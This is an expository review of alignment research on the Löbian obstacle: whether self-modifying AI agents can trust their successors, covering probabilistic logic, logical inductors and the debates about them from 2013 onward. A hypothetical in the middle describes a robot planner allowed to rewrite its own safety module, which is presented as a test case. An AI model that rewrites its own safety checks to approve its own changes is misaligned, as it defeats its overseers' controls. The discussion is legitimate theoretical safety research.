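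Even agents that meet conditions like these can coordinate badly. Demski and colleagues use an example in which an agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If each version is confident that the other presses red, each does best by pressing red, so both beliefs are correct and the agent gets only $5. Trusting the other version's beliefs does not help, because neither version has a false belief to correct. The agent needs a way to choose both moves together, or an assumption that such traps do not arise.

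### Estimates for actions the agent never takes

Conditional estimates are reliable only for actions that the agent sometimes takes. One fix is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a random bad action can be disastrous, and that an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken because it looks best. For example, suppose an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's moves, so defection looks profitable and the agent learns to defect.

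The coin case shows the same effect. If the successor rejects proposals to gamble and gambles only at random, the coin is fair on those occasions and the gamble looks worth $30, which favors accepting. If it then starts to accept proposals, nearly all its gambles happen on tails and the gamble looks worth about $10, which favors rejecting.

Random actions also break Appel's argument, which requires the later agent always to take the action with the highest estimate. But without random actions, the conditional estimates used in the argument may be meaningless. Making random actions rarer over time does not remove this conflict. Appel notes that an inductor's good behaviour is guaranteed only for actions whose probabilities sum to infinity over all turns. An endless chain with independent risks can survive only if those risks have a finite sum. So if one of the random actions would be fatal,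 the agent cannot take it often enough to guarantee learning about it and still have any chance of surviving for ever.

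## How much have researchers judged these schemes to achieve?

None of the schemes described so far gives a builder everything it needs to approve a successor, but researchers have disagreed widely about how close the schemes come. In 2013 one participant called the problem of trusting future copies nearly solved, while another doubted that it was worth posing. Researchers were often answering different questions. Some asked whether Löb's theorem still holds for high probability. Others asked whether an agent can endorse the principle it uses to form its beliefs, whether a computer could run the scheme, or whether real reasoners ever face the obstacle.

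### First reactions in 2013

Yudkowsky announced Christiano's logic in March 2013, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He considered it important mathematical news because it might overcome Tarski's limit on defining truth, but he thought it did not yet solve the Löbian obstacle.

He also mentioned a more tentative idea, a set theory in which every property defines a set. In ordinary set theory this rule leads to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it isn't. Christiano said in the discussion that, with probabilities, that set would have to be a member of itself with probability one half. Yudkowsky warned that the idea could easily fail.

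Yudkowsky was enthusiastic partly because of how the result came about. He, Christiano, Herreshoff and Bárász had spent a week at a workshop proving that one version after another could not work, or would not give a self-modifying agent. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed as if it might do both. Yudkowsky thought that without the aim of building such an agent, they would have produced only more impossibility results. One reader was encouraged that the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers had taken an interest. Another found the mathematics interesting but could not see that it mattered for AI safety.

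In April, a reader of Armstrong's post on Löb's theorem asked whether defining an agent that modifies itself without weakening its mathematics would be another very hard problem. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that this was "pretty much done", because an agent can trust its future copies probabilistically. This approach still needed a probability function P that was both defined and computable. Logical inductors met that condition in 2016.

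Another reader asked how Armstrong's finding compared with Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from assumptions about reasonable belief, and with Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Someone who had attended part of the workshop thought the finding worthwhile but not as important as either. He also rated graphical models, the dependence diagrams used in Pearl's work, far above Cox's theorem. Cox gave a new argument for using probability, whereas graphical models provided an efficient way to calculate with it. By that standard, Christiano's theorem is closer to Cox's, since it proves that an assignment exists without giving a method for using it.

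In an October 2013 version of their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff still described self-modification in probabilistic agents as wide open. This is compatible with the optimistic reply about copies, because they wanted a rule for when an agent should modify itself, and their example of the coin and the untrusted adviser shows that trust in a successor's beliefs does not provide one.

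### Was the result oversold?

Jacob Steinhardt was the most persistent critic. In October 2013 he joined a discussion with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and others, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy later published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Steinhardt denied that reflection was widely acknowledged as an important problem in AI. Yudkowsky answered that self-modification needs special rigour because one error can permanently change a system's purpose. He accepted statistical methods for parts that only form beliefs, such as a vision system.

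Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted every statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted them, but only for what they covered. After a thousand successful trials, he would accept that the next independent trial of the same kind had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. He worried that a far more intelligent system would operate under different conditions from those of the tests.

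Steinhardt put his criticism more directly in November, in the comments on Muehlhauser's post about overdue discoveries. He found Christiano's result interesting but thought MIRI had "oversold" it. He had seen no argument that AI systems would be worse than people at predicting themselves. He also noted that computers routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for every program.

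Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result, and called his own work a plausible but not obvious contribution. He still thought Steinhardt had missed the point, because nobody had a formal account of the reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", however easily people predict themselves. Another participant asked why anyone should care, since an AI could extrapolate from experience as people do. Steinhardt was milder, saying that human reasoning seemed so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that the theorems were an odd place to start.

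His example of program analysis led to a longer dispute. He explained that an analyser takes a program and a specification, such as a requirement that the program never use memory it has not set aside. The analyser proves that the program meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or gives up. An AI whose analyser gave up on a proposed change to its code could propose a different change. He added that an analyser can check its own code like any other program.

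The commenter JGWeissman replied that analysers avoid Löb's theorem only because they attempt so little. He had written one that checks whether each instruction in a program receives data of the right type, but he had worked out the structure of the proof himself and his software only filled in the details. He argued that a more general agent would have to find such structures on its own and, to rely on its future decisions, assert that its own proof system is sound. This last point answers Steinhardt's remark about self-checking, because an analyser can prove that its own code has no memory errors without proving that all its reports are true.

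Fallenstein argued that Steinhardt relied on the disputed principle himself when he assumed that a program would stay safe if it accepted only changes that came with a proof of safety. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason this way. He mainly objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was too abstract, and that every concrete example he knew from his own work counted against it. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that met the obstacle, but not a realistic self-modifying AI that did, because nobody could yet write down a realistic general AI of any kind.

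One participant did propose a concrete example, in which a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button, and pressing the button kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot's planner rewrite the whole program, including the module, and the planner proposes replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one. The question is whether the module would have to veto even this change.

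The module could show that the change makes the robot no less safe by proving that the two methods give the same results. It would fail if it had to prove that the robot will be safe from now on, as it would for the unchanged program. *Vingean Reflection*, which Demski wrote up in 2015, includes an extreme version of this problem, in which most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. Comparing the new program with the old one would let the module approve the sorting change but not a better planner, which is useful only because it will do things that the old one would not have done.

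### Do probabilistic reasoners face the problem at all?

Another critic in the same discussion argued that MIRI had probably misjudged the Löbian obstacle, because specialists in AI and automated proof had mostly ignored it or denied its importance. Defenders replied that MIRI had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal, and that most specialists were working towards nearer-term goals. One defender, who worked on computer systems, wanted to wait a decade or two before judging.

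MIRI's own researchers were not satisfied either. In 2015 Demski reported that Christiano's logic is subject to the procrastination paradox and that, as far as he knew, nobody had established whether it avoids the Löbian obstacle. Two proof-based repairs handled both problems, but this made it harder to say what was still missing. Model polymorphism, for instance, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, so the agent has no reason to destroy itself. Yudkowsky objected that it passes this test only in a technical sense, because the agent still wants a modified successor and trusts the copy only because the copy acts later, which counts as a modification.

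Open Philanthropy obtained outside reviews of MIRI's work in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three reviews of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (not the Kumar who wrote about Payor's lemma). The paper implements model polymorphism in HOL, a logic in which computers check proofs. It does not use probabilities, so the reviews do not assess Christiano's logic, but the reviewers also assessed logical models of self-trust in general.

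The external reviewer considered the work an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, and noted that nobody had yet applied it to an actual self-updating program.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were more doubtful. One thought that a probabilistic reasoner would probably not have the problem if it judged its reliability by the kinds of evidence that people use, and cited an essay by Christiano as expressing the same scepticism. The adviser considered the paper a promising approach to the obstacle in its narrow sense, the specific difficulty that proof systems have with themselves, but thought that agents could avoid that difficulty. In the broader sense, the difficulty of AI systems helping to build new AI systems, the adviser thought the obstacle was real but did not consider the paper a productive step towards overcoming it. The adviser nonetheless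 thought that anyone who found the matter obvious had probably not engaged with the argument for the research.

The other adviser expected future agents to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. Even for agents that relied on proofs, the adviser saw easier solutions. Designers could add enough soundness axioms for any finite number of successors, or let an agent improve its parts separately as long as each part kept certain weak properties.

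In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not meet problems similar to the Löbian obstacle, partly because people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI used logic because logic already has precise ways to express claims about what programs do. The research aimed to turn the intuition about human self-trust into a theory, and Soares cited the then-forthcoming paper on logical induction as a recent success.

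Soares argued that rules of thumb do not make the problem irrelevant. If they approximate a method that doesn't work, he said, they probably won't work well either, and self-referential sentences also arise in systems that aren't based on logic. MIRI had tried dividing an agent into parts and quickly found that this did not help. Adding finitely many axioms would help in a sense, but MIRI was studying the failure of agents that reason in arithmetic as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and had no plans to run such agents. Soares thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether people can make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

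The adviser and Soares therefore agreed that probability probably avoids the difficulty, and both cited humans as evidence. Humans do act on their own judgement without a proof that it is sound, but this is weak evidence because we can't learn from it what rule they follow or how far that rule would remain reliable. Christiano's assignment, an idealised probabilistic reasoner, procrastinates and gives probability 0 to its own reliability. Logical inductors support the prediction better, since they trust their later beliefs on everything but sharp thresholds, though Soares could cite them only as forthcoming work.

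### Verdicts since 2023

In March 2023, in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski wrote that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. He inferred this from the failure of Löb's theorem. His 2015 verdict addressed a different question, whether one particular scheme lets an agent approve its successors. The two claims are compatible because an agent to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply can still have no good reason to approve anything.

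In March 2025, Demski and colleagues distinguished these two points when they offered what they called sketches of the positive results that Armstrong had not supplied. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so each takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations.

In the simplest sketch, an agent starts by choosing a complete plan that specifies a response to every possible observation. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, so no version of the agent ever has to trust another.

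They also sketched a result for an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. This agent does have to trust its later self, but the proof needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that each self-modification can change exactly one other choice, and that the agent expects its later choice to be as valuable as the best one available. They called the restriction on self-modification obviously severe.

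Their proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. They thought Christiano's framework could make this reasoning consistent, but the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because no computer could feasibly run it. Logical inductors are computable, but Demski and colleagues judged that they do not yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory.

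A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about the later choice by allowing the agent's estimate of that choice to fall short of the best available value by up to ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. An agent might still prefer to modify itself for a smaller gain. To rule this out in the long run, learning would have to drive ε to 0 for all the relevant pairs of choices together, and the proof does not show that it does.

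Demski has since said that he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can apparently be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He would rather study agents that maximise expected value than agents that must prove each action safe. He was replying to a reader who had suggested avoiding the obstacle by keeping an AI's learning algorithm fixed and letting everything else improve. Demski doubted this would work for an algorithm that nobody fully understands, since the system might come to contain agents with their own views about self-improvement.

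He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, and hoped that Payor's lemma could replace it. Progress on cooperation has been slower. He still had no decision procedure for the probabilistic case in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, says only that the lemma "possibly" has a probabilistic generalisation. That is too cautious about the lemma, since Demski's rules are consistent, but it is reasonable about the lemma's use, because a known defector can exploit the rule for cooperating.

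James Payor was less inclined to abandon logic. In *Working through a small tiling result*, posted in May 2025, he traced the difficulty to requiring a proof of fixed length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. He thought an agent should instead show that, whatever happens, it will find a proof to justify its action at the time. A commenter proposed accepting successors that are only very likely to be good. Someone, apparently Payor, replied that anything achievable with probabilities should also be achievable in logic once researchers find some missing pieces.

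In the same reply, he asked what reason anyone has to trust that a given probability distribution is sensible about the safety questions that matter. Logical induction was the best computable approach he knew, though not a practical one. He thought even its probabilities could be "ungrounded", because the theory guarantees only that the total disturbance from bad probabilities stays finite over an infinite future. This is a serious objection for a builder that has to approve or reject a single successor at a particular time.
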